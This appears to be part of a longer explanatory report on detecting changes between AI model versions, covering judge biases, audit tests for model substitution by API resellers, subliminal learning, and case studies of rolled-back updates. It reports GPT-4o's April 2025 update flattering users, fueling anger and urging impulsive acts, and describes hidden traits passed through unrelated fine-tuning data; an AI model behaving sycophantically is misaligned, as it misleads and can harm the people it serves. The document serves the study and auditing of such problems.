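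Length preference can be measured in a similar way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 60% has a bias of 25 percentage points. If "longer" counts as the positive answer, the judge has a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 40%, which give a d' of 1.29 and a c of −0.39. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't remove this bias, because the same reply is longer in either position. If length varies at random between the two models, the preference instead acts as noise and lowers the judge's sensitivity.

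Model judges also seem to respond to word count more directly than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that the judges would call a long reply verbose even when a person thought the length was justified, though it doesn't show that they liked long replies.

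Testing for one bias can accidentally measure another. *Judging the Judges* tested whether judges favored formatted text over plain text, but the formatted version always came first. The study later added 50 mirrored pairs to separate the effect of formatting from the effect of order.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research connecting it to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, so judges may partly be rewarding familiar wording. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge showed some self-preference, and correcting for position made no difference. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones, yet its raw scores for them were lower than other judges' scores. This is probably because Terra gave low scores to everyone, so a judge's low raw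 scores for its own answers don't rule out self-preference.

This could distort a test of an update. If the company uses the old model as the judge, half of the replies are the judge's own, and it may score the new model's replies lower because they are less familiar. A judge from another company wouldn't be grading its own replies, but it may still find one version's style more familiar.

Attempts to remove a judge's bias can also make it miss real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests for this with two kinds of pairs. In one, the replies give the same answer but only one displays citations, so a tie is correct. In the other, both answers are correct, but one has moderately better reasoning and should win. A fix that produces more ties on both kinds has mostly made the judge less likely to pick any winner, rather than less biased. Adding judges helps only with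 errors they don't share.

### Telling who wrote what

Zhao and colleagues measured sensitivity and criterion for people and models doing the same task. Each trial presented a short story and two correct answers to a question about a character's thoughts or actions, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. The observer had to pick out either the AI answer or the human one. In the first series, people and GPT-4 judged answers by people and GPT-4. In the second, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as both judge and writer. More than 3,800 people each made one judgment, and the models made as many judgments as the people did.

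| Interrogator | Answers compared | d' when looking for the AI answer | d' when looking for the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

In this experiment, c measures a preference for the first or second position. GPT-4 strongly preferred the first, with a c of about −0.72 when looking for AI answers and −0.37 when looking for human ones. People showed no systematic preference in the GPT-4 series, and GPT-5 showed almost none when looking for AI answers (0.02).

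The d' values can be compared with each other but not with those from most two-choice tests, which divide by √2. They may also understate GPT-5's lead, because the researchers calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from only four verdicts in each order, and the usual correction for perfect scores limits a d' calculated this way to about 2.6.

GPT-4 could distinguish human answers from its own to some extent, but it attached the wrong labels. It scored −1.11, whereas it would have scored near zero if it had detected no difference. It relied mostly on length and tended to pick the longer answer as the human one, although its own answers were longer.

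People did poorly at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones, but the answers still differed measurably. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People kept treating length as a sign of AI, even though GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not longer than human ones. As a judge, GPT-5 made better use of punctuation, repetition and typos.

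A model judge may therefore detect an update that people miss. But the experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's success came from familiarity with its own writing, because each GPT model judged answers from its own generation. Two versions of a chatbot are also probably harder to tell apart than a chatbot and a person, since neither version makes many typos.

### Judging which is better

The question of which answer is better often has no definite solution, unlike the question of who wrote it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on questions of quality by asking them to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a highly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above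 the other on a five-point scale.

Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models matched them 41% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60% when it reasoned at length but only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though both are among the leading models at general agentic work. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so even 41% is not clearly worse than guessing.

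Some of the errors were familiar. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

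Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of those 18 right. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a score that low seems more likely to come from a consistent mistake about which differences matter, as with GPT-4's reversed labels, than from an inability to see differences.

The human standard is less solid than the 77% figure makes it seem, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Based on recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work; 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility; and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their choices. The reply conceded that a fairer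 conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

Models do much better when they are judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding model ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could learn from each result, while the models in *TASTE* had to predict experts' opinions without feedback.

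A company can therefore put more trust in a model judge's verdict that two versions write differently than in its verdict that the new version gives better advice. The second verdict needs checking against expert judgment or, where possible, against what happens to people who follow the advice.

### Putting a difference into words

A verdict of "different" doesn't show what has changed. To find out, a company can search many replies from both versions for words, or combinations of words, that are much more common in one set. The search can separate systematic differences from the random variation between any two samples, and a person can then read the examples and decide whether the pattern matters. It finds changes in wording more easily than changes in meaning. For example, a new habit of agreeing with the user may have no characteristic vocabulary.

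A language model can read samples from both versions and propose descriptions of how they differ, such as "the new version recommends seeing a docter less often". Researchers then have to test each description on fresh replies, because the model can give a plausible description of a difference that arose by chance. If it proposes 20 false descriptions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Running the whole procedure on two batches of replies from the same version shows how many false differences it reports.

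Even a judge that reliably separates two sources can misdescribe how it does so. Zhao and colleagues asked their interrogators to explain each choice, then compared the explanations with the features that predicted the choices. GPT-5 cited greater detail, readability and analytical tone as signs of AI writing, but it was more likely to judge text with those features to be human. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5's explanations scored about 0.30, compared with about 0.63 for human interrogators in the GPT-4 series.

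GPT-5's explanations often named features that did predict its choices, and their errors were mainly about direction. A company that asked such a judge what an update had changed might correctly learn that the level of detail mattered but hear that it had risen when it had fallen. Measuring the level of detail directly would catch that mistake.

### Models in place of ordinary people

Judges and lawyers have long had to guess what an ordinary person would think. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes asking language models instead. He repeated three published studies of lay judgment, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts.

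A model that sees two versions of a case together may shift its answers toward consistency or toward what the researcher seems to want. Arbel therefore ran each decision in a new session with no memory of the others and assigned the versions at random, treating every session as a separate participant.

The models reproduced several patterns in lay people's judgments that differ from what legal textbooks teach. When judging negligence, for example, they put more weight on whether someone had behaved as others do than on the costs and benefits of a precaution. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. But they were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. Arbel suggests using such results as a reference, like a dictionary, not as a final decision.

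Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same questions, and the rest gave ideal amounts. The researchers conclude that the models tracked human judgment fairly well and that no typical answer was wildly different. That seems too generous on some questions, given these medians.

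| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs that these answers lean toward governments and corporations. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people.

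The models' answers varied much less than people's did. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered together. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. More runs of the same model would make its typical answer more precise, but they would not add the variety of opinion found among different people.

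If a simulated panel's average answers closely match those of real people, the panel is useful for a first guess at what most people would think, especially on questions similar to those already checked against real answers. But the panel can't show what share of people would object to a change. In trademark law, confusion among 10% of buyers can be enough to support an infringement claim, and an update may likewise matter because it harms a small group. If that group's views differ from the typical ones, a panel that gives nearly the same answer every time will miss them.

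Arbel tested opinions, as did Patel and colleagues, and neither study tested whether a model would notice the same changes as a lay user. GPT-5 was far better than people at telling its own answers from human ones, so a simulated user based on such a model might report differences that few real users could see. Telling the model to behave like an ordinary person might change its reports without making them match what such a person would notice. A company could check by giving the same changed and unchanged pairs to the simulated users and a sample of real ones, then comparing the two groups' d' and c.

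## Statistical tests that compare outputs

A statistical test can compare two models without anyone judging the replies or even reading them. Most research on these tests concerns possible fraud. Many people use models through hosting companies and resellers, which could save money by quietly serving a cheaper or compressed model instead of the advertised one. The same methods can show whether a model has changed, if someone saved replies from the earlier version.

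### The two-sample test

The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and a suspect one, then calculates a distance between the two sets of replies. Because replies vary, this distance is rarely zero even if the models are identical, so the auditor has to know how large it tends to be by chance.

A *permutation test* estimates how often identical models would produce a distance between their replies as large as the one observed. The auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the models are identical, the original split is equivalent to a random one. If only 12 of the 1,000 random splits produce a distance as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012. An auditor who says "different" whenever p is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model. The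 people in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment often reported changes that had not happened, and nobody could set their false alarm rate in this way.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this approach to language models. Their distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two replies from the reference model to the same prompt, b and b′ are two from the suspect, k measures how similar two replies are, and E is the average over all pairs. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

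In a simple example, a prompt's answer is either "yes" or "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the suspect 60%. Two answers from the reference match 68% of the time, two from the suspect match 52%, and an answer from the reference matches one from the suspect 56%. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

Longer replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. This is efficient but can miss changes in how words combine. Suppose a prompt asks whether each of two drugs is safe. One model answers "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" the other half, while another answers "yes, yes" and "no, no" equally often. Both models output "yes" half the time in each position, so the MMD is zero, although they never give the same pair of answers.

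In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets and collected about ten 50-token replies per snippet. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

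They then audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced outputs with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would flag only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly monitoring would be expensive.

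### Cheaper signals

The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, described in the first section, used token probabilities. They repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x", requested one token in return, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then averaged each token's log probability in each of two periods and ran a permutation test on the differences between the averages. A probability provides far more information than a word. For example, estimating a 50% probability from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 2,500 replies.

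On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUC of 0.92. AUC here is the chance that a real change gets a higher score than a comparison of a model with itself, so guessing would give 0.5. Model Equality Testing scored 0.67 on the same small changes. The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, it needs probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. It also can't tell one kind of change from another. At one endpoint, it flagged a change in the token labels even though the probabilities were the same. The labels probably differed because of a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens.

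*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a later method that needs only text. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, rounding differences decide the tie, so both tokens appear when the prompt is repeated. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one token disappears. If one token is clearly the most likely to begin with, the same change has no visible effect. In the paper's mathematical model, as temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit when the top tokens are tied and falls to zero when one is clearly ahead.

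To find border inputs, they send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts and later compare them with three new answers to each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three new answers will be the same token a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, which is a good reason to average over several prompts.

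In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. The public log of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different one twice its size. The other seven lack direct confirmation. The researchers found no border inputs on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched.

Some tests are designed to identify which model produced the outputs. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, favorite colors and similar one-word answers in four languages. Models are poor at answering randomly, and each favors particular answers. For a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from two different models were typically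 0.46 apart. Answers from the same model served by two providers were typically 0.23 apart, but 10 of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that compression, updated weights or caching could explain such gaps without fraud.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares models using numerical questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and a single model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. On questions between these extremes, a model consistently gives an answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models are less likely to give. The auditor collects such questions, measures how often the trusted model's new answers differ from its earlier ones, and tests whether the suspect model's answers differ from those earlier answers significantly more often. Claude Opus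 4.6's new answers differed on 4.3% of its questions. One reseller's version differed on 19.7% and failed the test, while another's differed on 4.3% and passed. Of the 28 endpoints tested, 7 failed.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A reseller could also send only some of its requests to a cheaper model, so most replies an auditor sees would come from the advertised one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would rarely give. It requests short random strings, scores how unusual each one is for that model, and counts those above a threshold. Its figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because their strings were too hard to tell apart, and many of the excluded pairs were closely related models. Two versions of a chatbot are usually closely related too, so the method may do worse on updates.

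*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. The test uses five prompts, sent 50 times each, that ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compares how often the model picks each option. Given a list of possible substitutes, the same counts also show which one the reseller is using and for what share of requests. In simulations where half of the requests went to the substitute, the estimated share was typically off by six percentage points, or three with 200 answers per prompt.

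The table lists each method's requirements, cost and error rates. The error rates are not directly comparable, because some methods were tested on detecting a single step of training and others on detecting a completely different model.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, whole replies | Replies from both models | Under $1 per audit | 5% false alarms by design; median miss rate 23% |
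| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | An API that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year, checking hourly | AUC 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | First tokens at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, checking hourly | AUC 0.90 |
| Bruckner, one-word answers | A trusted copy of the model | A few cents at most for 240 queries | About 9.5% false alarms and 9.5% misses |
| Fang and colleagues, edge-of-knowledge questions | A trusted copy of the model | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus preparation | No false alarms in 44 tests; no misses in 155 |
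| Zhang and colleagues, random strings | A trusted copy and likely substitutes | 80 queries | 1.7% false alarms; 15% misses with 30% of requests diverted |
| Miao and colleagues, choices from lists | A trusted copy of the model | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | 5% false alarms by design; few misses if every request is diverted |

Forty-four tests without a false alarm are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

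### Significance and importance

Many of these tests become more sensitive as the sample grows, with no natural stopping point. Suppose the old version of the first section's invented chatbot agrees with mistaken claims at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of claims to put to each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

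Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% takes about 2,900 claims per version, a rise to 21% about 26,000, and a rise to 20.1% about 2.5 million. The p-value may be the same in all three cases, because it depends on the amount of evidence as well as the size of the difference. With a large enough sample, a two-sample test would detect a difference after almost any update. Justice Strong rejected the expert's eye as the standard in *Gorham* for a similar reason, which was that no imitation could ever pass it.

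Reporting the distance as well as the p-value helps, because the distance does not grow with the sample size. But a distance between texts measures differences in wording, not their consequences. The measure Gao and colleagues use compares the tokens at each position in two replies. If a new version adds a word to the start of every reply, each later token shifts by one position, and the old and new replies match almost nowhere. This counts as a far larger change than replacing the token "safe" with "dangerous" in a 50-token reply, which leaves 49 positions matching.

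Tests also detect changes that an auditor may not care about. Fang and colleagues compared several methods on five models under six setups, which varied the temperature, the instructions and the use of retrieved documents. Model Equality Testing caught all 60 substitutions, but it also flagged 29 of the 30 cases in which the model was the same. Their own method caught all 60 and flagged none of the 30. Most of those 29 results were false alarms only because the question was whether someone had replaced the model. Instructions and temperature do change a model's replies, so the test probably detected real differences. Similarly, when Miao and colleagues ran their own test with a system prompt that asked for lowercase answers, at least 99% of audits flagged DeepSeek's model, although nobody had replaced it.

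### Counting some changes as no change

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to build a standard of relevance into the test. An ordinary two-sample test has a single null hypothesis, that the suspect endpoint's replies come from one reference distribution. Their test uses a *composite null*, under which an endpoint counts as honest if any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups could have produced its replies. These setups include different temperatures, a default system prompt, penalties for repeating words, and compressed weights.

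The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply is to it. The surprisal s of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For each position in the reply, let H be the average surprisal the model would produce there and σ² the variance. The score for the whole reply at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

If the advertised model wrote the reply at that temperature, z should roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Changing the settings tends to shift the scores of all replies together, so the auditor finds the single temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Replies from another model still have unusual scores at any temperature. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the legitimate setups usually produce. In theory, 200 replies from the advertised model would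 include fewer than one such score on average, but the cutoffs for this count ranged from five to eight because some legitimate setups also produce unusual replies.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of 200 requests were diverted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing. Under the same composite null, Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions, and nor did the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which also needs a local copy of the authentic model. A test that must accept every legitimate setup will also accept most substitutions unless it can remove the effects of those setups.

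On long replies, the test caught the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer, at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to that release. The same release from another provider was much easier to catch. Substituting the previous release was the closest case in the study to an ordinary update, though the researchers did not report a test in which the old release answered every request.

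The list also strongly affects the verdicts. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalties from it, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits on short replies. With the full list, the test flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones.

The list also doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones. It allows 4-bit weights and a default system prompt, although 4-bit compression lowered accuracy in Kübler and colleagues' tests and a single line added to Claude Code's system prompt lowered an evaluation score. The composite null represents the changes an auditor thinks a provider may make without telling anyone. It helps settle whether customers got the model they paid for, but it doesn't show whether the replies got worse.

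### Behavior too rare to sample

If a behavior appears in a proportion p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior appears in 3 of every 10,000 replies, a sample of 250 replies, the size that Gao and colleagues used, has a 7% chance of including it. A sample of 1,000 has a 26% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/p replies, where p is the behavior's rate, or about 10,000 replies in this case.

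Partial substitution is much easier to catch. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, where p is the share of requests diverted to the substitute multiplied by the share of its replies that look odd. If 30% of requests go to the substitute and half of its replies look odd, p is 0.15, and 19 requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one odd reply.

Showing that an update made a rare behavior more common takes many more replies than seeing it once. By the earlier formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 6 cases per 10,000 replies requires nearly 80,000 replies from each version. The test also depends on recognizing the behavior accurately. A model judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies would flag about 100 of them in a sample of 10,000, along with at most three real cases.

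Testers can greatly reduce these numbers if they know which prompts are likely to produce the behavior. Suppose the behavior appears in 3% of answers about medicines and in no others, and 1% of users' requests are about medicines. Its overall rate is then 3 in 10,000, but about 100 medicine questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Sometimes even the training data doesn't show where to look. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes acquired the trait, producing replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this effect,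 called *subliminal learning*, in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a Gemma model.

A two-sample test might well detect a difference between the second model before and after training, since fine-tuning on code was detectable in continuations of Wikipedia. But unless the prompts included questions about animals, the result would give no reason to ask the model about cats. If the trait were dangerous, an auditor could know that the model had changed and still not know what to ask it.

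The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing because it trains only a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its API fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results. LoRA changes were also the hardest to detect with output tests in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments. In one small model, LoRA moved the weights about 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps. A training run long enough to pass on a trait might move them further.

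A company that has the weights of both versions can also compare their *activations*, the numbers each layer computes while a model processes text. The company feeds both versions the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other, so the random choice of words adds no noise. This can reveal a difference that has not yet affected any reply in the sample. The company can also search for texts on which the activations differ most and use them to decide which prompts to try. Chauvin and colleagues mention an existing method that chooses sensitive test prompts this way, using activations from a model's second-to-last layer.

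Almost any training changes a model's activations to some extent, so a company that checks only whether they differ will find it even harder to tell which differences matter. Researchers have to work out what a difference represents, then use the model's replies to confirm that it affects behavior. In the cat experiment, they might find that the retrained model's activations had moved toward those it normally produces for text about cats, and then ask it about animals. Outside auditors can do this with open-weight models, but for most commercial models they have only the replies and sometimes a few token probabilities.

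## Four model changes and who noticed them

Statistical tests can show that a model has changed, but in four well-documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, complaints led the company to reverse course. In most of these cases, the company's own tests had found little or nothing wrong. Much of the detail comes from the companies, which had reasons to present their decisions favorably.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

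OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that guided training. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

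Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, including those that tested behavior. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In the A/B test, users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off.

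Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarizing the same reporting as Khaleej Times, writes that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. The Decoder's account would mean that managers overrode experts who had named the fault, rather than weighing a vague unease against good numbers. The accounts may be closer than they look, since a tester who complains about a fawning tone could be describing sycophancy without using the word.

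OpenAI sided with the users in the A/B test. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this was a natural mistake for people whose main skill is improving measurable scores. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and nearly all of them supported the update.

The public backlash was large and fast. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

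The wider public reacted very differently from the people in the A/B test, although they were ChatGPT users too. One reason is that the test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how often people used the chatbot, and a flattering answer can do well on all of these. Lambert quotes another researcher, John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. After the launch, people could also read other users' conversations online, and praise that pleases the person who receives it can look absurd to a stranger. Time may also have mattered, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

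None of this shows that the average user disliked the update, because a backlash includes only the people who complain. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test measured the average preference correctly, and OpenAI's error was to base its decision on that average.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions early. It said it would announce even subtle updates; it had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The Decoder notes that the old version, which OpenAI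 restored, also had problems with sycophancy.

### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

A few months later, users complained about Claude while Anthropic's evaluations showed nothing wrong. The model's weights had not changed. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run it:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server between August 5 and September 4.
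- From August 25, misconfigured servers sometimes inserted odd characters or broken code into replies. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- An error in a compiler, the software that turns programs into instructions for a chip, made Haiku 3.5 sometimes choose the wrong tokens for almost two weeks.

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Bedrock, the Amazon service that also offers Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%.

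The share of users affected was larger. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and once that had happened, their next messages were likely to go there too. So one user could get many poor answers in a row while a colleague noticed nothing, and both would be describing their experience accurately. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of requests, but an individual user could infer little from that about how badly they were affected.

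An evaluation could miss this. Suppose Claude normally completes 90% of tasks, but only 80% when requests are misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, which few evaluations could detect. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 1.6 points. But a user whose messages kept going to the wrong server would see twice as many failures as usual.

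Another reason Anthropic gave is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). A test that scores only the final result will miss a mistake that the model goes on to correct, but a user watching it work may notice. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they could not easily look for examples themselves.

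By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic confirmed a problem with Opus 4.1 at the end of the month and opened a wider investigation in early September, about four weeks after the routing error began. It later thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

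Users had detected a real change, but some seem to have been wrong about its cause. A popular theory was that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had quietly swapped the model. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check that claim directly, though the faults the company described account for many of the symptoms.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, continuous monitoring, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. InfoQ quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and by the company's plan to rely even more on evaluations. He had a point about the compiler error, because a unit test can check whether the software picks a permitted token, regardless of how well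 Claude recovers from a wrong one.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks. Their symptoms varied widely, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, because three unrelated changes had affected different groups of users at different times. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

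**The lower effort setting.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because at the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to Anthropic, its tests had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks", latency being the time a user waits. The company judged the tradeoff worthwhile and explained it in a message inside the program.

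Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The tests had also shown a decline, so the dispute was over how much it mattered. Anthropic had averaged over many tasks, including easy ones on which less reasoning does little harm. Some of its loudest critics were engineers working on hard problems, for whom a shorter wait may not have made up for worse results.

Anthropic first responded by making the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed at medium, perhaps because they were content with it, because people rarely change defaults, or because they did not connect the setting with the poor results. On April 7, after more complaints, the company restored the high default, saying that users would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. It called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

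The bug that made Claude Code forgetful lasted from March 26 to April 10. The program kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because the program could no longer reuse stored work.

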